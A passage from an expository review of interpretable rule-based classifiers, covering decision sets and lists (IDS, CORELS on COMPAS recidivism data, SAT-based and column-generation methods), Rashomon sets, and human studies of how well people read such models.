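| CN2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 9.78 | 38 | all 6 |

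IDS is clearly better than CN2, the other learner of decision sets, producing a third as many rules with a third as many predicates in each. The comparison with decision lists depends on how one counts predicates. Lakkaraju and colleagues add the predicates of all preceding rules in a list to the length of each rule, because a reader has to know that none of those rules applied. By this count, the rules of the Bayesian list average 8.46 predicates. If its 11 rules are of similar length, each has about 1.4 predicates as printed, less than half of the decision set's 3.17.

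Counting the earlier rules makes sense, but doing so builds the paper's argument against lists into the measurement. It also overstates the work, because one false predicate is enough to rule out an earlier rule. CBA's figure of 8.60 must come from some other calculation or be a mistake, because the cumulative average for 32 rules of at least one predicate each can't be lower than 16.5.

The overlap figure also needs care, because 0.09 is probably the share of patients who satisfy more than one rule, rather than the average over all pairs of rules that the printed formula gives. Twelve rules make 66 pairs, so an average of 0.09 would mean that the average patient falls into about six overlapping pairs, which is hard to believe of a set designed to avoid overlap. Adding 9% to the 13% of patients whom no rule covers gives 22%, and Lakkaraju and colleagues say that the default label or the tie-break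 decided between 14% and 22% of cases across their datasets.

For up to about one case in five, then, reading a single rule isn't enough to know the label. In the experiments, cases that no rule covered got the most common label in the training data. When several rules applied, the label came from the one with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. This is the same as sorting the rules by F1 and using the first one that applies, so for overlapping cases the decision set behaves like a decision list whose order the reader can't see.

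### Forty-seven students

Lakkaraju and colleagues then tested whether people could use the rules. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, all familiar with "and", "or" and "if-then-else". Each student saw either the decision set or the Bayesian rule list learned from the medical data and answered twelve questions online.

Ten questions were true or false. A typical one described a patient with a respiratory illness who smokes and asked whether the student could be "absolutely sure" that the patient had lung cancer. The answer is no if the rule also requires an age of at least 50. This only makes sense as a question about the rules, because their AUC of 0.61 is too low for anyone to be sure of the patient's real disease. The other two questions asked for a short paragraph describing all the patients with a given disease. Two evaluators marked each paragraph right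 or wrong, and the analysis included only the 89% on which they agreed.

| Task | Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | correct | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | seconds per question | 28 | 36 |
| Description | correct | 81% | 17% |
| Description | seconds | 113 | 397 |
| Description | words | 31 | 121 |

The paper reports that students were 17% more accurate (15 percentage points) and 22% faster on the first task with the decision set. Their descriptions of the decision set used 74% fewer words and took 71% less time than those of the decision list. These figures count only correct descriptions. If the two groups were of equal size, only about seven students described the list correctly, so the averages are rough. The introduction also says that students were three times more accurate at describing the decision set, although 81% for the set against 17%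 for the list is closer to five times.

The students' mistakes are more informative than the averages. Students reading the list often forgot to exclude the patients covered by earlier rules, or described depression partly as not having lung cancer. These mistakes are impossible with a decision set, and they are the ones we would expect if the argument against lists is right. Students in both groups also sometimes explained one rule and forgot that the disease had several.

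The study had 47 students but tested only one decision list and one decision set. It gives good evidence that this list was harder to describe than this set. More students would have strengthened that finding but wouldn't have shown how other lists and sets compare, because the two models differed in more than the word "else". Different algorithms chose their rules and attributes, and the list described four diseases while the set described six. A better test would have presented one classifier in both forms or used many models of each kind.

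The tasks also favoured the decision set. A student could describe a disease by putting the relevant rules into words, and the marking guidelines required attention to "else" but didn't mention tie-breaks. The study never asked students to label a single fully described patient, which is the task a list does best. Lakkaraju and colleagues would reply that by interpretability they mean describing classes. That is a reasonable goal, but a doctor at a bedside may instead want to label one patient.

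### Other people's attempts

The three datasets are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the original experiments exactly. Filip and Kliegr wrote a new implementation, PyIDS, which computes each rule's cover and overlaps once and stores them. The original code recomputed them every time and had no function for classifying new cases. On one small test problem, both programs found the same decision set with deterministic search.

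PyIDS was up to several orders of magnitude faster, and took about four seconds with 35 candidate rules on a small dataset of iris flowers. But on public datasets similar in size to the originals, both programs needed too much computation to be practical. The 2016 paper reports that IDS handles hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes, and Filip and Kliegr could not explain the discrepancy. They also found that repeated runs of smooth local search on the same data can return quite different decision sets, which matters if a hospital plans to use one of them as its model.

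Antony and colleagues found a different weakness in IDS, its low coverage. On twelve datasets, IDS had an average accuracy of 0.82, compared with about 0.85 for random forests, but its rules covered only 35% of the test cases. On census data about income, they covered 6%, and the other 94% got the default label. In the 2016 medical experiment, the rules had covered 87%. But Antony and colleagues took their candidate rules from boosted trees instead of frequent itemsets, and they were promoting their own method.

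Still, that method used the same candidates and covered 97% of cases with an accuracy of 0.85, so the low coverage of IDS was avoidable on this data. The method first discards every candidate that is too long or too inaccurate. Then it repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most cases and deletes those that overlap with it too much. The user sets each limit directly, for example at most ten rules, whereas Antony and colleagues complain that the seven weights of IDS have no clear meaning.

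*An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* (2019) uses a simpler objective, the share of cases that a decision set labels correctly minus 0.01 for each rule. This makes it easy to see that an extra rule has to raise accuracy by one percentage point to be worth including. Exact solvers do not need the local search. According to *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020), one such method, which finds the fewest rules that fit the data perfectly, greatly outperformed IDS.

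Tie-breaks are also avoidable when there are only two labels. In *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (2017), Wang, Rudin and colleagues proposed Bayesian Rule Sets. Every rule predicts the same label and all remaining cases get the other, so overlapping rules never give conflicting predictions. The method selects rules from a mined collection by simulated annealing, using a probabilistic score that favours small sets, much as Bayesian Rule Lists favours short lists. IDS was meant to describe each class separately, but Bayesian Rule Sets does not, because the second label has no rules of its own.

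### Decision sets as explanations of black boxes

A decision set can also approximate another model, such as a neural network, if it is trained on that model's predictions instead of the patients' diagnoses. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues developed this idea into a post hoc method called BETA in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017).

BETA's rules have two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as men under 50, and the inner rules describe what the network predicts within it. In one example, men under 50 with past depression but no insomnia or melancholy are predicted to be healthy. A user who wants to know how exercise and smoking affect the predictions can restrict the outer conditions to those two attributes.

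The objective rewards agreement with the network, high cover, low overlap and few predicates. Fixed limits, such as at most 20 rules, replace some of the weighted terms. The search guarantees a score of about a fifth of the maximum, but again large constants give the empty set a very high score. Here the main constant grows with the fourth power of the number of itemsets, because each rule combines two of them. The limit on the number of rules does keep the terms from going negative in practice. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) also adds a constant in its proof, one "large enough" to keep a term positive.

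In the main test, BETA approximated a five-layer network that classified about 33,000 people as depressed or healthy. With an average of ten predicates per rule, BETA's explanation matched the network's predictions for about 85% of people. IDS and Bayesian rule lists trained on those predictions needed at least 20 predicates to match as many.

Thirty-three people then answered five questions each about one of the three explanations:

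| Explanation | Correct answers | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160 |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 |
| Bayesian rule list | 83.7% | 369 |

If each group had eleven people, it gave 55 answers, so each step in accuracy in this table is about three answers. The differences in time are larger. The last two rows are in the same order as in the Stanford study, though again each group read only one model. Another eleven people saw a version of BETA's explanation tailored to each question, and they got 98.3% right in half the time.

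In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues renamed the method MUSE. The user study has the same numbers of participants and the same results to the decimal as the earlier one, so it is evidently the same study. Agreement with the network at ten predicates per rule is now about 80%. The paper adds a survey of twelve people, who all preferred MUSE to LIME, a popular method that explains a model through many small linear approximations, each valid near one case.

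In the studies with five questions, the correct answers came from the explanation, not the network, so the scores don't measure how well people could predict the network.

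## Provably optimal rule models and the case for using them, 2017 to 2026

Users of the rule learners described so far can't tell whether a better model exists. If a Bayesian rule list is less accurate than a random forest, perhaps no short list fits the data well, or perhaps the sampler missed one that does. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presented CORELS, an algorithm that returns a rule list and a proof that no other list built from the same set of candidate conditions scores better on the training data.

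### How CORELS eliminates lists

The score of a list d is

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K$$

where ℓ(d) is the fraction of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ is a penalty for each rule. Lower scores are better. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth adding. That percentage stays the same however large the dataset is, whereas the prior in Bayesian Rule Lists loses its influence as the data grow.

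A rule miner supplies the conditions, and each rule predicts the most common label among the training cases that reach it. CORELS therefore only has to choose and order the conditions. It uses branch and bound, a search method that builds solutions piece by piece and drops a partial solution when no completion of it could beat the best solution found so far.

The partial solution here is a prefix, meaning the first few rules of a list. Later rules can't change the labels of cases that the prefix has already captured, so any mistakes on those cases are permanent. If a prefix has K rules and mislabels a fraction ℓₚ of all the training cases, then every list that starts with it scores at least

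$$b = \ell_p + \lambda K$$

Suppose the best list so far scores 0.35 and λ is 0.01. A prefix of three rules that mislabels 33% of the cases has a lower bound of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, so CORELS discards it. If the miner supplied 122 conditions, this eliminates 14,042 five-rule lists and all longer lists that begin with the same three rules.

The best score so far, 0.35, also limits the length of the optimal list. Each rule adds 0.01, so a list of 36 rules would score at least 0.36 even if it made no mistakes. The optimal list has at most 0.35/0.01 = 35 rules. Particular prefixes have tighter limits. If a two-rule prefix has a lower bound of 0.303, a list that starts with it can have at most four more rules and still beat 0.35.

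A rule that captures very few cases cannot prevent enough mistakes to offset its penalty. With λ = 0.005 and 6,000 training cases, each rule carries the same penalty as 30 mistakes. If a rule captures only 20 cases, deleting it adds at most 20 mistakes, so the shorter list scores better. Every rule in an optimal list must therefore capture at least 30 cases that the earlier rules left over, and by the same argument it must label at least 30 of them correctly. The miner can also safely skip conditions that hold for fewer than 30 cases. CBA and IDS have a minimum support too, but their users pick it by hand and may lose good rules.

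Two further bounds save the most time. The first applies to prefixes that contain the same conditions in different orders. These capture the same cases, so CORELS keeps only the most accurate ordering. For 1,000 conditions and lists of up to ten rules, this alone reduces the maximum number of prefixes by a factor of about 360,000. The second bound counts unavoidable mistakes. If 40 defendants satisfy the same conditions, and 25 reoffended while 15 did not, every list misclassifies at least 15 of them. CORELS adds such mistakes to a prefix's lower bound before later rules classify those cases.

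Which bound matters most depends on the data. On the recidivism records described below, CORELS took about a minute on average. Without the bound on unavoidable mistakes, it used up about 250 GB of memory after more than two hours and still had no proof. On police records of weapon searches in New York, the comparison of orderings was the crucial one, and removing it raised the running time from about a minute to more than an hour. CORELS usually finds the best list quickly and spends most of its time proving that there is no better one, as its runs on the weapon data with 46 conditions show:

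| Penalty per rule | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

The proof of optimality applies only to lists built from the mined conditions. In the recidivism study, these conditions had at most two predicates each, and someone had to divide ages into bands beforehand, so a list with different bands might be better. The proof also covers only the training data, so it doesn't guarantee that the list is best for new cases. Angelino and colleagues expect CORELS to have trouble proving optimality when many relevant attributes are closely correlated.

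### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and computing a score requires answers to more than 130 questions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of its scores in Broward County, Florida, and argued that they were racially biased. Angelino and colleagues used ProPublica's records on 6,907 defendants to predict who would face a new charge within two years. With λ at 0.005, a typical optimal list was:

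```
if age 18 to 20 and male                         then yes
else if age 21 to 22 and 2 to 3 prior offences   then yes
else if more than 3 prior offences               then yes
else                                             no
```

(An example at the start of their paper gives the ages in the second rule as "21 to 23", which doesn't match the age bands in the rest of the paper.) The three rules predict the same label, so their order makes no difference, and the model could also be written as a decision set with a default label.

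Over ten test sets, CORELS rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one test set to another, so the difference is too small to separate them. Logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, boosted trees, RIPPER and Bayesian rule lists did not differ significantly in accuracy from CORELS either.

This is strong evidence that the secret formula and the long questionnaire added nothing to accuracy in this county. But 54% of the defendants had no new charge, so answering "no" for everyone would be 54% accurate, and none of the methods improved on that by much. The list also had some advantages in the comparison. It learned from the same county's records, while COMPAS was a finished product. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, and Angelino and colleagues counted 5 or more as "yes", which treats a 5 the same as a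 10.

When Angelino and colleagues included race among the attributes CORELS could use, none of the optimal lists used it. Yet the lists wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones, and wrongly predicted no reoffending more often for white defendants, much as COMPAS did. They suggest this is because the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for the white defendants. Because the list uses only age, sex and past crimes, anyone can check that explanation and argue about whether a court should use those attributes, whereas outsiders can only compare scores for COMPAS.

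### The smallest decision set that fits

Under the recidivism list, the only reason for a defendant's "no" is that no rule applied to him. A decision set with rules for every label gives a direct reason for a "yes" or a "no", and several researchers have looked for the smallest such set that fits the training data. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

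The paper defines the size of a decision set as the number of predicates plus one for each rule's label. If the data contain all eight kinds of patient, the clinic's scanning policy has a smallest set of size 11:

```
if smoker and respiratory illness        then scan      (size 3)
if smoker and at least 50                then scan      (size 3)
if non-smoker                            then no scan   (size 2)
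if no respiratory illness and under 50   then no scan   (size 3)
```

To test whether a set of size N exists, the method lays out N slots in a row. Each slot holds either a predicate or a label, and a label ends a rule. Some variables record what is in each slot. Others record, for every patient and every slot, whether the patient has satisfied all the earlier predicates in the current rule. The formula then imposes these requirements:

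1. Every patient enters the first slot of every rule.
2. A patient moves from a predicate to the next slot only by satisfying the predicate.
3. A patient who reaches a label has that label in the data.
4. Every patient reaches at least one label.

The 62-year-old smoker with no respiratory illness satisfies "smoker" in slot 1 but fails "respiratory illness" in slot 2. She is tested again from slot 4, where the next rule starts, satisfies "smoker" and "at least 50", and reaches "scan" in slot 6. The program starts with N = 1 and increases it until the solver succeeds, which gives the smallest possible set. Treating each label separately is faster. The clinic's policy then needs one search of up to 6 slots and another of up to 5, instead of a single search of up to 11, and the solver's work can grow exponentially with the number of slots.

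An earlier SAT method minimised the number of rules instead. By that measure, three rules of 100 predicates each are better than five rules of 20 each, although most readers would surely prefer the five. Minimising the number of predicates makes the search harder, however, because the formula grows with the product of the numbers of slots, patients and attributes. With 100 slots, 1,000 patients and 50 attributes, that product is already five million.

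Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, avoid this by having the solver find one rule at a time instead of a whole set. In the first stage, the solver looks for a rule that covers at least one patient with the right label and nobody with the wrong one. It uses as few predicates as possible, so it finds the shortest rules first. The program then forbids that rule and repeats the search until no rules are left. It skips a rule if a single earlier rule of the same length or shorter already covers all the same patients.

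The second stage picks the smallest collection of these rules that covers every patient. This is the set cover problem, for which good solvers already exist. Suppose rule A covers patients 1 and 2 with two predicates, rule B covers patients 3 and 4 with two predicates, and rule C covers all four patients with five. Choosing C minimizes the number of rules, but A and B together have only four predicates.

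Ignatiev and colleagues compared the methods on 1,065 training sets, which came from 71 datasets, each prepared in three ways and split five times. Each method had half an hour per training set.

| Method | What it minimises | Training sets solved |
|---|---|---|
| One search for the whole set | predicates and labels | 351 |
| One search for the whole set | rules, then predicates | 398 |
| One search for the whole set | rules only | 578 |
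| Two stages | predicates | 800 |
| Two stages | rules only | 802 |

On the training sets that both methods solved, the older rule-counting method produced decision sets with an average of 116 predicates, compared with 62 for the two-stage method when it minimised predicates. Skipping redundant rules was essential, because it cut the average number of rules in the first stage from 19,604 to 564.

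All of these methods require a perfect fit to the training data. If two patients have the same attributes but different labels, the program removes one and fits the rest exactly. This brings back the problem CN2 was meant to solve, because rules that fit noisy records perfectly also fit the noise. Some of the smallest sets contained thousands of predicates. A set that large isn't readable even if no smaller one fits perfectly, and a doctor would be better served by a short set with a few errors.

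*Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* reports that perfect decision sets were also the most accurate on test data, averaging 86% on the datasets that every method could solve, compared with 81% for RIPPER and 44% for CN2. This ranking is hard to trust because the test marked a case as wrong whenever a rule with the wrong label applied to it, even if a rule with the right label also applied. CN2 relies on an order or a vote to settle such conflicts, so the test probably marked many of its correct predictions as wrong.

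The same paper also describes a version that accepts some errors in exchange for smaller sets. At its strictest setting, it solved 1,024 of the training sets with an average size of only 4.2, which the paper calls a striking achievement. However, more than 400 of the resulting models consist of a single label, which they predict for everybody. These models are easy to read, but they don't distinguish between patients.

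### Generating rules only when they help

CORELS needs a ready-made collection of conditions, and the two-stage method tolerates no errors. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) avoids both restrictions for decision sets in which every rule predicts the same label and the other label is the default. The user limits the total size, again measured as the number of predicates plus the number of rules, and the algorithm minimises errors within that limit.

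They write the task as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each possible rule has one unknown, which is 1 if the set includes the rule and 0 if it doesn't. With 50 predicates to include or omit, there are about 10¹⁵ possible rules, far too many to write down. Column generation starts with a few rules and adds others only when they would improve the solution:

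1. Solve the problem for the rules collected so far, but allow fractions, such as half of one rule and half of another. This makes it a linear program, a much easier kind of problem.
2. Read off the prices that come with the solution. Each patient who needs a scan has a price μᵢ, roughly the benefit of covering that patient with a rule. Each unit of size has a price ρ.
3. Search for a new rule whose benefits exceed its costs at these prices. If there is one, add it and return to step 1.
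4. When no such rule exists, choose the best whole-number combination of the collected rules.

For a rule of size c that wrongly covers w patients, the test in step 3 is whether

$$w - \sum_i \mu_i + \rho c < 0$$

where the sum runs over the patients whom the rule covers correctly. Suppose a rule with two predicates wrongly covers two patients and correctly covers four, whose prices add up to 3.2. If ρ is 0.3, the result is 2 − 3.2 + 0.9 = −0.3, so the rule is worth adding.

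Allowing fractions cannot make the best result worse, so no real decision set can have a lower error than the solution of the linear program. If that solution has a total error of 41.3, every set of permitted size must have an error of at least 42, because errors come in whole numbers. A set with an error of 42 is therefore optimal, and a user who stops at a set with an error of 45 knows that no other permitted set can improve on it by more than three.

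This guarantee is available for datasets with up to about 2,000 cases and a few hundred predicates. For larger datasets, Dash and colleagues limit the search to 10 or 20 minutes and look for new rules using random samples of the cases and predicates, so they lose the guarantee. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) also gives up the guarantee, because continuing to a proven optimum would take too long in practice.

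In tests on 15 datasets, column generation gave the best trade-off between accuracy and size on seven, while none of the three recent methods it was compared with did so on more than two. When Dash and colleagues tuned it for accuracy alone, it was competitive with RIPPER and sometimes produced a much simpler model.

It minimises an approximation of the number of wrong predictions. If three rules wrongly cover one patient, they count as three errors, because all three would have to be removed to correct the prediction. Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, prove that minimising this measure can produce arbitrarily bad results. In a version of their example, 100 patients need a scan and two don't. There are 100 available rules, each covering a different one of the patients who need a scan and both of those who don't. Using all the rules misclassifies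 only two patients. But by the approximate measure each rule adds two errors and removes only one, so the algorithm chooses no rules and misclassifies 100 patients. Günlük and Lawless still use this measure because the exact one makes the program much larger, and they find that the approximation works well on real data.

Guarantees for faster, greedy methods also need checking. Antony and colleagues published a false theorem guaranteeing that their high-coverage algorithm achieves at least 38% of the best possible coverage. Unlike the guarantee for IDS, it would at least have excluded useless answers, because an empty set has zero coverage. For a counterexample, suppose nine districts have 99 patients each, 11 of them smokers, and one more smoker lives elsewhere. The candidate rules are one for each district and one for smokers. The algorithm picks the smoker rule first because it covers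 the most patients, 100. If the overlap limit is 10%, it then deletes all nine district rules, since smokers make up 11% of each district. The district rules would have covered 891 patients, so the algorithm achieves only 11% of the best possible coverage. Its good results in experiments don't depend on the theorem.

### Many lists, equally good

A proof that a list has the best score doesn't show that it is the only good list. CORELS learned ten recidivism lists, each from data that left out a different tenth of the records. Seven were like the one above. The other three had a fourth rule, which predicts "yes" for defendants aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Whether a 24-year-old with two prior offences gets a "yes" therefore depends on which tenth the researchers left out.

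Limiting the attributes produces an even starker disagreement. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, all ten portions gave the same list:

```
if more than 3 prior offences                  then yes
else if age under 25 and 2 to 3 prior offences then yes
else                                           no
```

This list is also about as accurate as COMPAS, but it predicts "no" for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, whereas the earlier list predicts "yes".

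Researchers call the collection of all models that score nearly as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to compute this set exactly for rule lists up to a chosen length. Finding every good list takes more computation than finding one, because the search can discard less. If the best score is 0.35 and the user wants all lists within 0.01 of it, the search must keep a prefix with a lower bound of 0.355, which CORELS would discard. The search also can't keep only one ordering of the same conditions if it has to return every good list.

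A rule list still fully explains how the model reached its prediction. The 19-year-old can see that he got a "yes" for being male and under 21. But the list can't explain why the court should use that rule when another list, about equally accurate, would have given him a "no". Someone chose between them, and their accuracy doesn't justify the choice. This weakens any claim that the rules reveal what matters for reoffending. It also means that a court could choose among good lists on other grounds, such as fairness, with little loss of accuracy.

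Günlük and Lawless build one fairness criterion into column generation. In lending, for example, the user could limit how much the refusal rate among applicants who would repay differs between groups. The algorithm then looks for the most accurate decision set within that limit. They give the algorithm five minutes, compared with several hours for an earlier method that searches for optimal decision trees under fairness constraints, and report a modest loss of accuracy. People must still choose which requirement to impose, and other research has shown that some fairness requirements conflict, so no model can satisfy them all.

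### Rudin's case and its limits

Rudin, who helped to develop CORELS, published the final version of her argument against explaining black boxes in 2019. She argues in part that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable. She therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. As a weaker alternative, she suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

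Either rule would depend on a serious search for a readable model. Otherwise, a company could run one greedy learner, get a poor list and claim that the black box was necessary. CORELS makes this excuse harder to defend, because it can show how well the best list of a given kind fits the training data. But a poor result from CORELS doesn't prove that the black box was necessary, because a readable model of another kind might do better.

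Angelino and colleagues also argue for short models on practical grounds, because every extra input is another chance for a mistake. Even a public risk score with only nine factors led to a lawsuit after officials miscalculated it in serious criminal cases. A court may also be unable to verify some inputs, such as a defendant's answer to the COMPAS question about whether they often have barely enough money to get by. If a list needs only age, sex and prior offences, the court can take all three from its records.

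The weakest part of the case is the general claim about accuracy. The recidivism data suit this claim unusually well. Nine very different methods all reached about 66%, so there was apparently little more to learn from these records, and using a three-rule list sacrificed little accuracy. Earlier results were more mixed. Bayesian rule lists came close to random forests on strokes, but falling rule lists lost six points of AUC on spam, and IDS did worse than CN2 on its medical data.

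Later comparisons don't settle whether readable models are as accurate as black boxes. A decision-set method won a competition for interpretable models of credit risk run by the credit-scoring company FICO, according to Günlük and Lawless. But the 2026 study by Antony and colleagues included DefragTrees, a method that simplifies a collection of decision trees into fewer rules. Its accuracy differed from that of random forests by more than 10% in some cases, and its longest rule had at least eight predicates on seven of the twelve datasets. The evidence suggests that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes on tables of meaningful attributes, but a user has to check each case.

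A more basic limit, which Rudin accepts, is that the attributes must be meaningful, and the pixels of a photograph aren't. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS is not designed for raw images. They suggest using separate classifiers for the parts of an image and combining the results with CORELS. That could produce a rule such as "if wheel and windscreen then car", which anyone can read, but the reader still wouldn't know how the system had recognised a wheel. Text has a similar problem. A rule can easily test whether an email contains the word "refund", but testing whether the writer is asking for one requires another model, which may itself be a black box.

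## Do people understand rule models? Tests from 2011 to 2026

Rudin's case for readable models depends on people being able to read them. Most designers of rule learners never checked this, and the study of 47 students by Lakkaraju and colleagues compared only one decision set with one decision list. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. Some wanted a model they could trust, some wanted clues about causes, and others wanted to check that decisions were fair. A model may serve one of these purposes and fail at another, so a test must first specify what readers should be able to do.

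Simulatability is the easiest ability to test. In Lipton's strict version, a person should be able to step through every calculation that leads from an input to the model's output in a reasonable time. The work depends on the case as well as the size of the model. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 endpoints, but a reader answers only ten questions. With a list of 40 rules, a reader checks one rule for a patient who satisfies the first, and all 40 for a patient who gets the default. Lipton concludes that rule models aren't inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

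If trust means confidence that a model will usually be right, accuracy on test data is enough and nobody has to read the model. If it means feeling at ease with a model, a person can trust one for no good reason. Lipton also considers trust as a willingness to hand decisions over to a model. Then it matters which cases the model gets wrong, because people should keep supervising a model that fails on cases they would get right.

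People who read a model may also hope to find errors in it. Lipton describes a model from 2015 that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less of the care that kept them alive. Measuring accuracy on test data from the same hospitals could not expose the flaw, because those data contained the same pattern. The researchers found it by inspecting the model.

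### Working out the output by hand

In 2011 Huysmans and colleagues published an early comparison of decision tables, decision trees and rules. A decision table is a grid that gives the outcome for each combination of conditions. Participants answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with tables than with the other formats, so if-then text may not be the clearest way to present a small rule model. But tables grow quickly as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so a table that covers them stays readable only if many combinations can share an entry.

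In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations needed to run a model on one input and gave 1,000 participants two kinds of task. In one, participants worked out the model's output. In the other, they were given the output for one input and had to say what it would be after a small change to the input. Accuracy on these tasks fell as the number of operations rose.

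Other studies had found that larger models are sometimes easier to interpret. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, point out that the disagreement could come from different definitions, models, tasks or subject areas. They therefore used only decision sets and ran the same experiments with three tasks in two subject areas.

### Prescriptions for aliens

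Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The decision sets described either the meals aliens like or the medicines that suit them. Because the rules were about aliens, nobody could answer from what they already knew about food or medicine.

Each participant took part in one experiment, which varied one kind of complexity. In the size experiments, the sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each output had 2 or 5 terms. Other experiments added 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that can recur in several lines. In some sets, each concept had a name and a separate definition, while in others it was written out in full wherever it occurred. The remaining experiments varied how many times the alien's features appeared in the set, from two to five.

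Here is an invented question in the same format:

```
Observations   hoarse, sore throat

Preferences    if anxious or (dizzy and hoarse)
                 then sedatives or vitamins
               if (hoarse and sore throat) or sleepy
                 then (antibiotics and vitamins) or painkillers
               if dizzy and sore throat
                 then antibiotics

Medications    antibiotics: Aerove, Adenon, Athoxin
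               painkillers: Pelun, Parvox
               sedatives:   Sarvil, Sonex
               vitamins:    Vexil, Vorane
```

A simulation question asks for a treatment that suits this alien:

1. The alien is neither anxious nor dizzy, so the first line doesn't apply.
2. The alien is hoarse and has a sore throat, so the second line applies.
3. The third line requires dizziness, so it doesn't apply.
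4. The second line accepts an antibiotic together with a vitamin, or a painkiller alone. Aerove with Vexil is correct, and so is Pelun.

In a verification question, participants see a treatment, such as Adenon alone, and judge whether it suits the alien. Adenon alone doesn't, because the antibiotic must be given with a vitamin. In a counterfactual question, they might see Pelun and judge whether the answer would change if the alien were anxious instead of hoarse. Pelun suits the original alien, but after the change only the first line applies, and it requires a sedative or a vitamin, so Pelun no longer works. Participants have to go through the set twice and compare the results.

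Lage and colleagues measured whether each answer was right, how long correct answers took, and how hard participants rated each question, from 1 to 5. The table shows the estimated change in response time.

| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in the output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
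| One more repetition of the alien's features | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |
| Counterfactual instead of simulation, size experiments | +21.0 s | +13.7 s |

Intermediate concepts slowed people down the most, and repetition had no statistically significant effect. Size had significant effects in only one subject area. The text identifies that area as meals, but the table of results suggests it was medicines, where the p-values for lines and output terms are much smaller.

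The result for named concepts surprised Lage and colleagues. In the example, we could define "inflamed" as "hoarse and sore throat" and use that word in the second line. That makes the line shorter, but the reader has to look up the definition. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may prefer one long line to two short ones, and that the result could change if the concept were familiar or occurred more often.

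None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they probably spent more time on harder questions instead of making more mistakes. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the size experiment with medicines, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions. If 90% of participants got a simulation question right, about 69% would get the counterfactual one right, compared with about 50% if they guessed yes or no.

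Lage and colleagues conclude that designers of decision sets should worry more about length and new concepts than about overlap, which Interpretable Decision Sets penalises with two of the seven terms in its objective. But they treat repeated terms as equivalent to overlap, and rules can have one without the other. "Smoker and under 50" and "smoker and at least 50" share a term but no patient, while "smoker" and "at least 50" share no term but may share many patients. The experiment therefore shows that repeating a term slows readers only a little, not that they cope well when two rules give the same patient opposite labels.

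These results cover 367 of the 900 people recruited. After a tutorial, participants had to answer three practice questions correctly, and anyone who failed got a second set of three. Lage and colleagues excluded those who failed both sets, along with six people who took more than five minutes on a question. The response times therefore describe people who already had some skill with logical rules, which most recruits did not show. Most of those included were under 50 and had a bachelor's degree. Lage and colleagues note that the tasks suit expert users better than laypeople, and that some of those excluded might have learned with more training.

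### Noticing when the model is wrong

People can work out what a model will predict without knowing whether to believe the prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 participants. The experiments used linear regression models, which add up weighted features, so the results don't transfer directly to rules.

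Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with a model's help. Some had a model with two features (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others had a model with eight. Within each group, only some participants saw the model's weights. Everybody saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same predicted prices, so any differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

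The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of twelve apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. They guessed the model's predictions most accurately when they saw the weights of a two-feature model, and least accurately when they saw the weights of an eight-feature model.

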